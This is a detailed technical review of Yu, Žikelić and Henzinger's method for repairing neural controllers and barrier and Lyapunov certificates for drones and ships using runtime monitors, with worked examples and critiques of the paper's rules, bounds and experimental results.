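# Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger on repairing neural controllers and certificates through runtime monitoring

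## Learned controllers, certificates and unknown dynamics

A controller, or policy, is the part of an autonomous machine that chooses the next action based on the machine's current situation. Engineers now often use neural networks as controllers, since a network can learn manoeuvres that are hard to derive by hand. Training alone doesn't prove that the network will behave safely, for example that it will keep a drone away from a wall. Control theory has an older tool for such proofs, called a certificate. This is a function that assigns a number to every situation the machine can be in, and it proves a property such as safety if the numbers meet certain conditions everywhere. Researchers can now train a second neural network as the certificate, together with the controller. Both networks can still be wrong in some situations, and nobody can check them by calculation without knowing the machine's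 equations of motion.

In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger proposed a way to repair a neural controller and its certificate network without the equations for the system's dynamics. A monitor watches the system run and flags states where something goes wrong, and the method then retrains both networks on those states. The paper appeared online in December 2024, and the researchers presented it at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in Philadelphia in early 2025.

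Emily Yu and Thomas Henzinger were then at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA), and Đorđe Žikelić was at Singapore Management University. Yu wrote her doctoral thesis on certificates for hardware verification, according to her Leiden University profile. Žikelić works on formal proofs for learned controllers, especially under random disturbances. Henzinger leads ISTA's *VAMOS*, a European project on monitoring software while it runs, and the project helped fund the paper.

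### Safety and stability for a drone

One of the paper's two test cases is a delivery drone flying through a city full of other drones. Eight numbers describe the drone at any moment: three coordinates, three velocities, and the roll and pitch angles. Together they make up its state, x. The controller π maps the state to an action, which here consists of the vertical thrust and the angular accelerations for roll and pitch. The dynamics f then fix how fast each of the eight numbers changes:

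ẋ(t) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

The model has no noise, so each starting state leads to exactly one run. Yu and colleagues also assume that f is Lipschitz continuous, which means a change in state or action changes the motion by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

Safety means that no run from an initial state enters a given set of unsafe states, such as those in which the drone touches an obstacle. Stability means that the distance between the drone and a set of goal states shrinks to zero over time. A delivery needs both, and Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger call the combination "stability-while-avoid".

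Safety is hard to enforce because the action that makes a crash unavoidable may come long before the crash. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026), which repairs controllers for systems with known equations of motion, gives the example of a car going too fast to brake before an obstacle. The car is not yet in an unsafe state, so a rule that forbids only actions leading directly to a collision would let it reach that speed. A useful certificate therefore has to set the limit earlier, by marking off a region of states that the controller will never leave.

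### Barrier functions and Lyapunov functions

A barrier function B is a certificate for safety. In the version that Yu and colleagues use, B has to be continuously differentiable and meet three conditions:

- **Initial condition:** B(x) ≥ 0 at every initial state.
- **Safety condition:** B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
- **Non-decreasing condition:** L_f B(x) + B(x) ≥ 0 at every state where B(x) ≥ 0.

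L_f B is the Lie derivative, the rate at which B changes as the system moves. It is the gradient of B multiplied by f(x, π(x)). Because it depends on the controller as well as the system, a barrier function that is valid for one controller may fail for another.

B is zero or above at the start of a run and negative at every unsafe state. Since B changes continuously along the run, the drone could reach an obstacle only if B fell through zero. The non-decreasing condition prevents this because it requires B's rate of change to be at least zero when B = 0. Despite the condition's name, B may fall while it is above zero, but its rate of decrease can't exceed its current value. If B starts at b, it is therefore still at least b·e^(−t) after t seconds. If it starts at 2, for example, it is still at least 0.27 after two seconds, and it never reaches zero.

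B may fall, but only at a limited rate, so that a drone can approach an obstacle without leaving the safe region. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea of a barrier back to the 1940s, when Nagumo showed that whether runs can leave a set depends on how they move at its boundary. Some later methods banned movement towards danger throughout the safe region, not only at its boundary. That keeps the system safe but is far too strict, because a drone that started a long way from every obstacle could never move closer to one.

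The three conditions have a gap at B = 0. Ames and colleagues also require the gradient of B to be non-zero wherever B = 0. An earlier statement of their theorem omitted this requirement, and Yu and colleagues omit it too. Without it, a system can meet all three conditions and still become unsafe. Suppose the state moves right at speed 1 from x = 0, every state with x ≥ 1 is unsafe, and B(x) = −x². B is zero at the start and negative on the unsafe set. The only state with B ≥ 0 is the starting point, where the rate of change of B is zero, so all three conditions hold. But the system enters the unsafe set after one second. This flaw in the stated conditions affects only runs that begin at B = 0 and is probably minor in practice. Requiring B > 0 at every initial state would close the gap, since the exponential bound would then apply from the start.

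For stability, the certificate is a Lyapunov function V. It is zero on the goal set, and everywhere else it is positive and its rate of change along a run is negative. The usual picture is a ball losing height in a bowl whose lowest point is the goal. Proving stability-while-avoid requires both a barrier function and a Lyapunov function.

### Training the controller and the barrier function together

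Before neural networks, most methods for finding certificates searched among polynomials or relied on an expert to supply one by hand, which in practice limited them to small systems. The newer approach makes both π and B neural networks and trains them on a single loss, a number that training tries to push down to zero. The loss that Yu and colleagues use is a sum with one term for each barrier condition:

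- L_Init = the average of max(−B(x), 0) over sampled initial states
- L_Safe = the average of max(B(x), 0) over sampled unsafe states
- L_Non-dec = the average of max(−L_f B(x) − B(x), 0) over sampled states where B(x) ≥ 0

A state that meets its condition adds nothing, and a state that breaks it adds the size of the breach. An initial state with B = −0.3 contributes 0.3 to its average. If B equals 1 at some state and is falling at a rate of 1.5, half a unit faster than the condition permits, that state contributes 0.5. (An unsafe state with B exactly zero slips through at no cost, although the safety condition demands a negative value. Some other methods add a small margin to prevent this.)

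Only L_Non-dec involves the controller, while the other two loss terms depend on the value of B at a state. Training can therefore make the controller safer only through the rate of change of B, which depends on f. Without f, one can still estimate this rate by running the system for a short time Δt and dividing the change in B by Δt. This gives the value of the loss but not its gradient with respect to the controller's parameters, which training also needs.

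### How SABLAS trains a controller through an unknown system

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For every parameter, the algorithm computes how a small change would alter the loss, then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. For the controller, this requires computing how the parameter affects the action, how the action affects the drone's next state, and how that state affects the value of B. If the system can be run but not differentiated, the algorithm can't compute how the action affects the next state, so it can't compute the controller's gradient this way.

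Qin, Sun and Fan (2022), in *SABLAS*, found a way round the break, and their method supplied the networks that Yu and colleagues later set out to repair. They first fit an approximate model of the dynamics, f_nom, to recorded data. Using the model alone would restore the chain, but the loss would then describe the model's behaviour instead of the drone's. SABLAS combines the two. From a state s(t) it computes the model's prediction of the next state,

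s_nom = s(t) + f_nom(s(t), π(s(t)))·Δt,

and then adds the difference between the real next state and this prediction:

s̄ = s_nom + [s(t + Δt) − s_nom].

The two copies of s_nom cancel, so the value of s̄ is the real next state, but the algorithm treats the bracket as a constant when it computes gradients. Suppose the model predicts an altitude of 30.0 metres and the drone's actual altitude is 30.2, which is the value the loss uses. The algorithm differentiates only the model's prediction to work out how a little more thrust would have changed that altitude, and it treats the 0.2-metre difference as constant.

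Qin and colleagues prove that the resulting loss has a gradient for the controller and approaches the true loss as Δt shrinks, though they concede that the gradient is not exact. A poor model can therefore slow or misdirect training, but if Δt is small, a violated condition at a sampled state still shows up in the loss. Consistent with this, SABLAS kept a high safety rate in simulations when they deliberately made the model worse, while a version that computed the loss from the model alone did less well. The models were modest, with a linear approximation for the drone fitted to 10,000 states and a small neural network for a ship fitted to 100,000. Qin and colleagues point out that real hardware would be harder, because sensor noise can swamp a difference taken over a very short time.

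SABLAS's loss also has a term that keeps the controller close to an existing one that flies to the goal but ignores obstacles, so training must trade safety against progress toward the goal. Some more recent work avoids this trade-off. The method in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) learns the dynamics first, then a controller and then a barrier function, and enforces safety as a constraint while the system runs.

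### What a loss of zero leaves open

If the training loss reaches zero, every condition holds at every sampled state, but the loss does not measure any other state. B may still dip below zero or fall too fast between two samples. Networks tend to vary smoothly, so states near one that satisfies the conditions often satisfy them too, but a proof of safety needs them to hold at every nearby state.

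The samples also cover the state space sparsely. Qin and colleagues collected a million states in training. Spread evenly over the drone's eight dimensions, these would give fewer than six values per dimension, and the networks also take in the states of the eight nearest other vehicles, which adds many more dimensions. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) make the general point in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* that the number of grid points needed to check a certificate to a fixed precision grows exponentially with the dimension. The actual samples are spread unevenly, because they come from runs of the current controller and include only states it reached.

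Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions may fail in testing even after training reaches zero loss. A statistical bound on how often this happens holds only if the test situations come from the same distribution as the training data. Their own experiments do not all meet this requirement, because they trained with stationary obstacles but tested with moving ones as well.

In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) feed whole regions of states through the network instead of single points. They compute guaranteed bounds on the values that B and its rate of change can take in each region, and penalise the worst value within those bounds. Zero loss therefore proves that B satisfies the certificate conditions throughout those regions. However, they need the equations of motion to bound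 the rate of change.

### White-box and black-box settings

In the white-box setting, the equations and the distribution of any noise are known. A verification program can then check the barrier conditions over the whole state space, and a state where they fail can be added to the training data.

In the black-box setting, f is unknown. Yu and colleagues assume that one knows the state space, the possible actions and the unsafe and goal sets, and has an engine that runs the system. A simulator whose code is closed or too complicated to analyse could serve as this engine. The controller is open to inspection, which retraining requires. A companion paper, *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues, 2024), uses "black-box" more strictly, for settings where the controller is also unknown and one sees only the states at finitely many moments.

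"Unknown dynamics" can also mean that the equations are only partly unknown. In *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume that engineers can list every kind of term that might occur in the equations and lack only the coefficients. One noise-free recording of the system can then replace the equations, provided it is varied enough and has at least as many samples as the list has terms. An automated solver can use this replacement to check a barrier function at every state. The proof depends on the list being complete. Yu and colleagues make no assumption of this kind, and they write that without one, nobody can guarantee correctness in the black-box setting.

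### The two repair tasks

Yu and colleagues start from a controller and a certificate that some other method has already trained, and they pose two problems. The first, "policy certification and repair", is to determine whether the system has the required property under the given controller and, if it does not, to repair the controller. To do this repair, their algorithm retrains both networks, because a changed controller generally needs a changed certificate. The second, "certificate certification and repair", is to determine whether the certificate proves the property for the given controller and, if it does not, to repair it by changing only the certificate's parameters.

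A single collision shows that the controller is unsafe, but no finite number of collision-free runs can show that it is safe.

Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, similarly separate the two kinds of repair in the white-box setting, for systems that meet a new obstacle after deployment. They first try to repair the certificate around the obstacle with the controller fixed, and change the controller as well only if that fails. This order makes sense because leaving a working controller alone is less risky than retraining it. But repairing the certificate alone can succeed only if the controller is already safe. If some run under that controller ends in a collision, no valid barrier function exists for it, so retraining B alone cannot work.

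## How to find violations and retrain on them

Yu and colleagues define a monitor as a function that takes the states observed so far, x_0, …, x_n, and returns 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The simplest monitor, which they use as their baseline, flags a violation when the running system enters an unsafe state.

Suppose a vehicle drives straight at a wall. Its distance from the wall is x metres, the controller sets its speed, and every state with x ≤ 1 is unsafe. The vehicle starts at x = 4, the controller holds it at 2 metres per second, and a monitor observes it every 0.1 seconds. The simple monitor raises its first flag after 1.5 seconds, when the vehicle is already in the unsafe set, but the controller should have slowed down earlier. The unsafe state is also poor training data for the controller, because the one loss term that depends on the controller covers only states where B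 ≥ 0.

The simple monitor also can't detect a failure of stability in a finite run, because a drone that is still far from its goal after an hour might converge to it later.

A certificate helps with both problems because its conditions apply at every moment of a run. If B falls too fast or V rises, the monitor can detect this from two successive observations, long before a crash and without waiting for the run's outcome. Yu and colleagues say they know of no earlier method that used certificates to monitor controllers at runtime.

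### The checks in CertPM

The Certificate Policy Monitor, CertPM, looks for property violations and certificate violations together. For safety, it returns 1 at the observed state x_n if any of these holds:

1. x_n is unsafe.
2. x_n is an initial state and B(x_n) < 0, which breaks the initial condition.
3. B(x_n) < 0, which the paper lists as a breach of the safety condition.
4. B(x_n) ≥ 0, but B's estimated rate of change plus B(x_n) is negative, which breaks the non-decreasing condition.

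For the fourth check, CertPM waits for the next observation and estimates the rate from the two values of B:

L̂_f B(x_n) = (B(x_{n+1}) − B(x_n)) / (t_{n+1} − t_n)

With a fixed interval Δt, a state passes this check exactly when B(x_{n+1}) ≥ (1 − Δt)·B(x_n). Yu and colleagues use a 0.1-second interval in their experiments, so B may fall by at most a tenth of its value between observations.

For the vehicle, take B(x) = x − 2, which is 2 at the start, falls by 2 per second, and is negative throughout the unsafe set. At x = 4 the vehicle just meets the non-decreasing condition, since B's rate of change plus its value is −2 + 2 = 0. At the next observation, x = 3.8, the sum is −2 + 1.8 = −0.2, which is a violation. CertPM can compute this once it observes x = 3.6, 0.2 seconds into the run and 1.3 seconds before the vehicle enters the unsafe set.

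A certificate violation shows that this B can't serve as a proof for this controller, but it doesn't prove that a crash will follow. If the vehicle held its speed until x = 2.5 and then stopped, CertPM would raise the same flag, although the run would be safe. The fault behind a violation may lie in B, the controller or both.

The third check is named after the safety condition, which is breached when B ≥ 0 at an unsafe state. As printed, though, the check flags every state where B is negative, including safe ones. This is probably deliberate, because the paper's other monitor uses the same set of states. A negative B means that the run has left the region that B marks as safe, which is worth recording. But the check gives no earlier warning than the rate check. If B is non-negative at one observation and negative at the next, the rate check flags the earlier state at the same moment. The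 monitor still catches every breach of the safety condition, because the first check flags all unsafe states, whatever the value of B.

CertPM treats a single breach as a violation, which makes sense only because the system has no noise. With random disturbances, a valid certificate can move the wrong way on a single step by chance. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore accumulate evidence over many steps before raising an alarm.

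### How accurate the estimated rate is

The estimate is an average over the interval, while the barrier condition concerns the rate at its start. Yu and colleagues cite a bound on the difference between the two:

ε = ½·Δt·(C_B·L_f + C_f·L_B)·C_f

Here L_f on its own is a Lipschitz constant that limits how sharply the motion F(x) = f(x, π(x)) can change from one state to another. It is not the L_f in the Lie derivative L_f B. C_f is the largest possible speed of the state, C_B is the largest possible size of B's gradient, and L_B limits how sharply that gradient can change.

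To derive the bound, let r(s) = ∇B(x(s))·F(x(s)) be B's rate of change s seconds after the observation x_n. Over that time the state moves by at most C_f·s, which limits how much the gradient and the motion can change. Averaging over the interval then gives the bound:

|r(s) − r(0)| ≤ (C_B·L_f + C_f·L_B)·‖x(s) − x_n‖ ≤ (C_B·L_f + C_f·L_B)·C_f·s

|L̂_f B(x_n) − L_f B(x_n)| ≤ (1/Δt)·∫₀^Δt |r(s) − r(0)| ds ≤ ½·Δt·(C_B·L_f + C_f·L_B)·C_f

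The bound is zero for the vehicle at constant speed, because neither the gradient of B nor the speed changes. If the controller instead slows the vehicle to a speed of exactly x − 2, the fastest that B permits, then C_B = 1, L_f = 1, L_B = 0 and C_f = 2, so the bound is 0.1. The true rate at x = 4 is −2 and the estimate is about −1.90, so the error is just under the bound. Because the estimate understates how fast B falls, a controller that drove about 5% faster than B permits would still pass.

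Yu and colleagues describe L_B as the Lipschitz constant of B, but the derivation needs the Lipschitz constant of B's gradient. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, use that definition and prove the same bound without the factor of ½. The factor is absent because they allow a full interval's travel between any two moments in the interval. Their method learns a barrier function from recorded runs and tightens the rate condition by this amount so that the condition also holds between observations. CertPM has no such margin. Adding one would require values for L_f and C_f, which one could estimate from data but not calculate without the equations. In the black-box setting the bound is therefore mainly a reason to sample often. Sensor noise limits how much this helps. An error of 0.01 in each of two successive values of B can shift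 the estimate by 0.2 at Δt = 0.1, and by more at shorter intervals.

The bound also fails for barrier networks that use the ReLU activation function, max(z, 0), as many do. ReLU makes B piecewise linear, so its gradient jumps wherever two linear pieces meet and no finite L_B exists. For example, if B(x) = 1 − |x| and the state moves right at speed 1, consecutive observations at x = −Δt/2 and x = Δt/2 give the same value of B. The estimated rate is then 0, but the true rate at the earlier observation is 1. Shortening the interval doesn't reduce this error, though it makes an observation less likely to fall so close to a point where the gradient jumps.

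Kinks in B take up no volume in the state space, but they can still determine whether a system is safe. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which B = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| marks off a diamond-shaped region. Some control action satisfies the rate condition wherever B has a gradient, yet every run that starts in the diamond with x₂ above 1/5 leaves it, whatever the controller does. The problem is at the top corner, where an action that raises B on one side of the kink lowers it on the other. The barrier theorem that Yu and colleagues state requires a continuously differentiable B, so strictly it doesn't cover ReLU networks.

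### Predicting violations with PredPM

CertPM reports violations at states the system has already visited. The Predictive Policy Monitor, PredPM, estimates how soon a violation could occur. It applies only to safety, and at each observation it computes three times:

- v_U, the time until the system could enter the unsafe set
- v_S, the time until it could reach a state where B < 0
- v_N, the time until it could reach a state that breaks the non-decreasing condition

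For each of these sets S, PredPM looks for the shortest time T in which a point could get from the current state into S, if it starts at the current velocity v_0 and its acceleration never exceeds a_max:

minimise T subject to dx/dt = v, dv/dt = a, |a| ≤ a_max, x(0) = x_n, v(0) = v_0, x(T) ∈ S

This problem replaces the unknown dynamics and the controller's future actions with a point that can accelerate in any direction, so the answer is a worst case. If the vehicle at x = 4 could accelerate by up to 2 metres per second squared, it could enter the unsafe set in 1 second, instead of the 1.5 seconds it takes at constant speed. It could reach x = 2, where B falls to zero, in about 0.73 seconds. The set for v_N is harder to handle, because it depends on how fast B would change at states the system hasn't visited, and Yu and colleagues don't explain how PredPM estimates this.

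If the system's acceleration stays within a_max, the exact minimum time to reach S is never longer than the time the system actually takes. But PredPM only approximates this minimum, by dividing time into steps and using gradient descent to choose an acceleration for each one. Gradient descent can miss the fastest route, and then the estimate is too long and the warning may come late.

A companion method by Henzinger and colleagues uses a Taylor expansion of recent states to predict where the system is heading if its motion continues smoothly. PredPM instead computes how soon a violation could occur in the worst case, and will tend to warn more often.

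The user sets a threshold for each estimate, written ξ_U, ξ_S and ξ_N. The paper is inconsistent about how PredPM applies them. In the introduction, the monitor warns when the remaining time is below a threshold, but under the formal rule it warns when v_U > ξ_U, v_S > ξ_S or v_N > ξ_N. Read literally, the formal rule with ξ_U = 0 would trigger a warning at every safe state, however far from danger.

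The reported violation counts indicate that, in the experiments, PredPM warned when an estimate was below its threshold, contrary to the printed rule. According to the appendix, PredPM with all three thresholds at zero is equivalent to CertPM, which found 548 violations in the drone test. Lowering ξ_N to −1 reduced the count to 146, while keeping ξ_N at zero and raising the other two thresholds to 2 increased it to 1,000. If PredPM warns when an estimate is below its threshold, higher thresholds should produce more warnings. Under the printed rule, they would produce fewer. The remaining setting, [0, 1, −5], gave 355 violations. This is also consistent with warning below the threshold, since all three values are lower than those in [2, 2, 0], the setting that gave 1,000.

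Negative thresholds make sense because the estimates can be negative. Once the system is inside one of the three sets, the estimate is presumably minus the time it needs to get out. With a threshold of −1 for v_N, the monitor would then ignore breaches of the rate condition that the system could end within a second. One sentence in the appendix fits the printed rule, since it advises raising ξ_N to make the monitor less sensitive. But elsewhere the paper advises lowering ξ_N for the same purpose and using positive thresholds to get earlier warnings, so the printed inequality and the appendix sentence are most likely mistakes.

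### Retraining on the flagged states

Yu and colleagues give the repair procedure for safety as Algorithm 1. It takes a controller π, a barrier function B, a number of runs D, the times t_0, …, t_N at which to observe each run, and, for PredPM, the three thresholds.

1. Build the chosen monitor and create an empty set for new training data.
2. Sample D starting points from the set of initial states.
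3. Run the system from each starting point and observe its state at each of the chosen times.
4. Add every state at which the monitor returns 1 to the new data.
5. Sort the flagged states into three training sets: initial states for the loss term L_Init, unsafe states for L_Safe, and states where B ≥ 0 for L_Non-dec. A state can belong to more than one set.
6. Retrain both networks, or only B, on these sets with the barrier loss.

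For the vehicle's run from x = 4 to x = 1, CertPM and the sorting step give:

| Position x | B(x) | Rate of B plus B(x) | Why CertPM flags it | Training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 | Not flagged | None |
| 3.8 to 2.0 (10 states) | 1.8 to 0 | −0.2 to −2.0 | B falls too fast | L_Non-dec |
| 1.8 to 1.2 (4 states) | −0.2 to −0.8 | Condition doesn't apply | B is negative | None |
| 1.0 | −1.0 | Condition doesn't apply | Unsafe, and B is negative | L_Safe |

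The unsafe state adds nothing to the loss, because B is already negative there. All of the loss comes from the ten states from x = 3.8 to x = 2.0, where it rises from 0.2 to 2.0 and averages 1.1. If B stays as it is, the controller can remove this loss only by slowing the vehicle to x − 2 metres per second or less, which means at most 1.8 at x = 3.8, 1 at x = 3, and zero at x = 2. The vehicle then never gets closer to the wall than 2 metres.

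Changing the controller also changes where the vehicle goes next, so the recorded next state can no longer be used to estimate the rate. The learner has to briefly rerun the system from each flagged state. That is easy in a simulator, but with a physical drone someone would have to return it to the same position and velocity.

PredPM's early warnings are useful while a system is running, but their value as training data is less clear. Suppose PredPM flags the vehicle at x = 4 because it could reach a state where B is negative within a second. The flagged state goes into the set for L_Non-dec, but its loss is zero because the vehicle still meets the rate condition there. Including such a state can help keep retraining from breaking a condition that now holds, but it doesn't show what to correct.

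### Why one pass may not be enough

The four states from x = 1.8 to x = 1.2 enter no training set, although CertPM flags them. This is consistent with the barrier conditions, which don't constrain B at a safe, non-initial state where B is negative. But it means the learner can change B at these states without increasing the loss. Suppose retraining produces a new B that equals 1 for every x ≥ 1.8 and falls in a straight line to −1 at x = 1. The new B doesn't fall at any of the ten states in the rate set, and it is negative at the unsafe state, so the loss on the new data is zero. The controller hasn't changed, and the vehicle still drives into the unsafe set at 2 metres per second.

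A second round of monitoring would expose this. The new B drops from 1 to 0.5 between x = 1.8 and x = 1.6, more than the permitted tenth, so CertPM would flag x = 1.8. Since B is now positive there, the state would go into the rate set. More generally, whenever a run starts with B ≥ 0 and the monitor observes it in the unsafe set, that round must add at least one state with a positive loss, unless B is exactly zero at an unsafe state. This is because either B is still non-negative at the unsafe state, or it turned negative earlier and the rate condition failed at the state just before that.

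The paper is again inconsistent here. Yu and colleagues describe a loop between monitor and learner that continues until the monitor finds no more violations, and the algorithm then treats both networks as repaired. But Algorithm 1 makes only one pass and stops after retraining, without checking the result. In practice, Yu and colleagues sometimes used more than one round, for example two for a ship's barrier function. Qin and colleagues had already suggested such a loop with a verification program in place of the monitor, but left it to future work because verification takes too long for large networks. Yu and colleagues instead use observed runs, which need much less computation but reveal violations only on the sampled runs.

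Even the full loop may never finish, because retraining can fix the flagged states but break others. The pseudocode makes this more likely by retraining only on the new states. In the example, the new states include no initial state, so nothing in the data keeps B from turning negative at x = 4. Retraining on the original data as well would reduce this risk. Yu and colleagues mention "additional training data", so their implementation may combine the old and new data, but Algorithm 1 doesn't include that step.

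### The version for Lyapunov functions

For stability, CertPM checks only the certificate, because there is no property violation to look for. It flags a goal state where V is not zero, any state where V is negative, and a state outside the goal set where V is positive but V's estimated rate of change is zero or above. The repair algorithm then puts each flagged state into one of two training sets, one for states inside the goal set and one for states outside it. The loss penalises the square of V at goal states and any increase in V elsewhere.

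A network that outputs zero at every state would pass all three checks with a loss of zero, even though it would prove nothing about stability. A Lyapunov function V must be strictly positive outside the goal set, but the printed check flags only negative values, and the check on V's rate of change skips states where V is zero. Yu and colleagues rely on the network's output layer to keep V positive, but the layer they describe only prevents negative values. Requiring V to be at least some fixed positive multiple of the distance to the goal would rule out the all-zero network.

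## How to judge a repair, and what the experiments show

Yu and colleagues tried their method on two simulated tasks that Qin and colleagues had built for SABLAS. In one, the delivery drone crosses a city among 1,024 other drones flying preset routes. In the other, a ship navigates a river with 32 other ships. The ship's state consists of its two coordinates, heading, two velocities and rate of turn. The ship has far fewer neighbours than the drone, but its weight makes it hard to manoeuvre, and it can't climb over an obstacle.

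The monitor observes the drone 1,200 times and the ship 2,000 times, at intervals of 0.1 seconds, so a drone run lasts two minutes and a ship run lasts three minutes and 20 seconds.

Both repairs start from networks trained with SABLAS. SABLAS's public code repository, MIT-REALM's *Safe Control for Black-box Dynamical Systems via Neural Barrier Certificates*, includes trained controllers and barrier functions for both tasks, so anyone can check how well these published networks perform before a repair.

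### Scores that measure time

Yu and colleagues score a barrier function and its controller by three shares of time:

- SR, the safety rate, is the share of time the system spends outside the unsafe set.
- BR is the share of time during which B ≥ 0.
- NDR is the share of time during which B meets the non-decreasing condition.

For a run of length T, SR is the fraction of time the state x(t) spends outside the unsafe set X_u. It equals (1/T)·∫₀ᵀ [x(t) ∉ X_u] dt, where the bracket is 1 when the state is outside X_u and 0 otherwise.

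SR measures how long collisions last but gives little information about how many there are. Suppose one controller touches another drone for 1.2 seconds in each of 50 two-minute runs, and a second controller has 49 clean runs and spends 60 seconds in contact in the last one. Both have an SR of 99%, although the first collides in every run and the second in only one. With real drones, the first contact would probably end the flight, so the number of runs with a collision matters more than how long the collisions last. Lv and colleagues, for instance, report the percentage of 200 runs that succeeded.

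A high SR also doesn't show that the drone delivers anything. Qin and colleagues used the same safety rate but also recorded how often the vehicle reached its goal in time. They found that controllers trained with rival methods tended to brake near other vehicles, which kept them safer but often made them miss the goal. Yu and colleagues' main drone results don't include a completion score.

### The drone repair

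Yu and colleagues monitored 1,000 drone runs, retrained the controller and B together, and scored the result on 50 further runs. They did this separately with CertPM, with PredPM at three settings, and with the baseline monitor, which flags only unsafe states. Žikelić calls these "hard safety violations" in the talk *Neural Control with Certificates for Safe Autonomy* (2025). The numbers in brackets are PredPM's thresholds ξ_U, ξ_S and ξ_N.

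| Monitor used for the repair | Violations found | SR (%) | Unsafe time (%) | BR (%) | NDR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before repair) | – | 93.99 | 6.01 | 87.03 | 45.38 |
| Baseline | 878 | 96.61 | 3.39 | Not given | Not given |
| CertPM | 548 | 99.13 | 0.87 | 100.00 | 90.66 |
| PredPM [0, 0, −1] | 146 | 99.06 | 0.94 | 100.00 | 90.11 |
| PredPM [0, 1, −5] | 355 | 98.67 | 1.33 | 100.00 | 90.12 |
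| PredPM [2, 2, 0] | 1,000 | 99.09 | 0.91 | 100.00 | 91.67 |

In an average two-minute run, the drone spent 7.2 seconds in unsafe states before the repair, 4.1 seconds after the baseline repair and 1.0 second after the repair with CertPM. The baseline reduced the unsafe time by 44% and CertPM reduced it by 86%. This comparison is the best evidence in the paper that certificate violations make useful training data. All four repairs that used these violations had an SR at least two percentage points higher than the baseline's.

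The differences among those four are less certain. Yu and colleagues conclude that CertPM is slightly better at repairing the controller and PredPM at repairing the barrier function. CertPM's lead in SR over the best PredPM setting is 0.04 points, or 2.4 seconds of flight across all 50 runs, which one collision could account for. PredPM's lead in NDR comes from a single setting, and the other two scored below CertPM.

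Yu and colleagues report only averages, whereas Qin and colleagues also reported the standard deviation over their 50 runs. CertPM and the baseline differ by 151 seconds of unsafe flight, so chance is a less likely explanation for that gap. Still, each row gives a single result, with no sign that Yu and colleagues repeated the retraining from different random seeds.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the monitor and how much from extra training. Yu and colleagues write that they initialised the drone networks with 10,000 state samples. Qin and colleagues trained on a million samples but used 10,000 to fit their model of the drone, so Yu and colleagues' figure could refer to either step. If it refers to training, they trained the starting controller on a hundredth as many samples as Qin and colleagues used, and more ordinary SABLAS training might also have removed some of the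 collisions. The table has no row for the same amount of further training on unflagged states, a comparison that would have settled this.

In a smaller test in the appendix, Yu and colleagues repaired the controller that Qin and colleagues had trained and published. They used a Lyapunov function as well as the barrier function, and monitored 10,000 runs in each round. Over 50 random runs, the repaired controller was safer on average and reached its target in fewer steps. This is limited evidence that the method can improve a fully trained controller, and that the added safety needn't come from flying more slowly.

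### The unexplained violation counts

The table lists 548 violations for CertPM and 878 for the baseline. CertPM flags every unsafe state, so on similar runs it should find at least as many violations as the baseline. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy.

The totals are also far too small. A thousand runs with 1,200 observations each give 1.2 million observed states. If the drone is in an unsafe state 6.01% of the time, the baseline monitor should flag about 72,000 of them. CertPM should flag several hundred thousand, because the original B met the rate condition less than half the time.

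The numbers may be counts of runs with at least one flag, since the highest is exactly 1,000, the number of monitored runs. That wouldn't explain CertPM's lower count, because CertPM would still flag every run that the baseline flags. Yu and colleagues may have kept only some of the flagged states for retraining, or monitored different numbers of runs.

Without knowing what the counts mean, we can't tell whether the certificate-based monitors did well because they chose better states or because the learner received a different amount of data. Taken at face value, the counts would mean that PredPM at [0, 0, −1] achieved a much better repair than the baseline with a sixth of the data, which would be striking.

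### Why the repaired barrier function is not a proof

Yu and colleagues treat the rise in BR and NDR as evidence that they repaired the barrier function. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, for reasons the paper doesn't discuss.

The simpler problem is that NDR stays below 100%, while a proof requires the rate condition to hold wherever B ≥ 0. After the repair with CertPM, B violated this condition 9.34% of the time, or about 11 seconds in each two-minute run. Some of these violations may be errors in estimating the rate from observations 0.1 seconds apart. Unless all of them are estimation errors, the repaired B is not a valid certificate for the repaired controller. It may still be of some use, since Henzinger and colleagues note that an incorrect certificate can be good enough in parts of the state space.

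The other problem is with the condition that B must be negative at every unsafe state. Lv and colleagues call this condition separation, because it lets us use B to distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. Yu and colleagues describe BR as the share of time during which B meets the safety condition, but BR only measures how often B is non-negative, which is the wrong sign at an unsafe state.

After the repair with CertPM, BR was 100.00% and SR was 99.13%. If both scores come from the same 50 runs, the drone was in an unsafe state 0.87% of the time while B was non-negative. Even allowing for rounding, B had the wrong sign during more than 99% of the unsafe time. The three PredPM repairs have the same problem.

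The original B was negative 12.97% of the time, and the drone was in an unsafe state 6.01% of the time, so B could have been negative at every unsafe state the drone visited. Whether it was can't be determined from the scores. Retraining may therefore have made B worse at separation even though both of its published scores went up.

This can happen if B is raised everywhere. The vehicle from the previous section drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second and is unsafe within 1 metre of it. Its barrier function was B(x) = x − 2. Adding 4 gives B(x) = x + 2, which still falls at 2 per second, so the rate plus the value is now −2 + (x + 2) = x. This is never negative in front of the wall, so BR and NDR are both 100% even for a run that ends in a crash.

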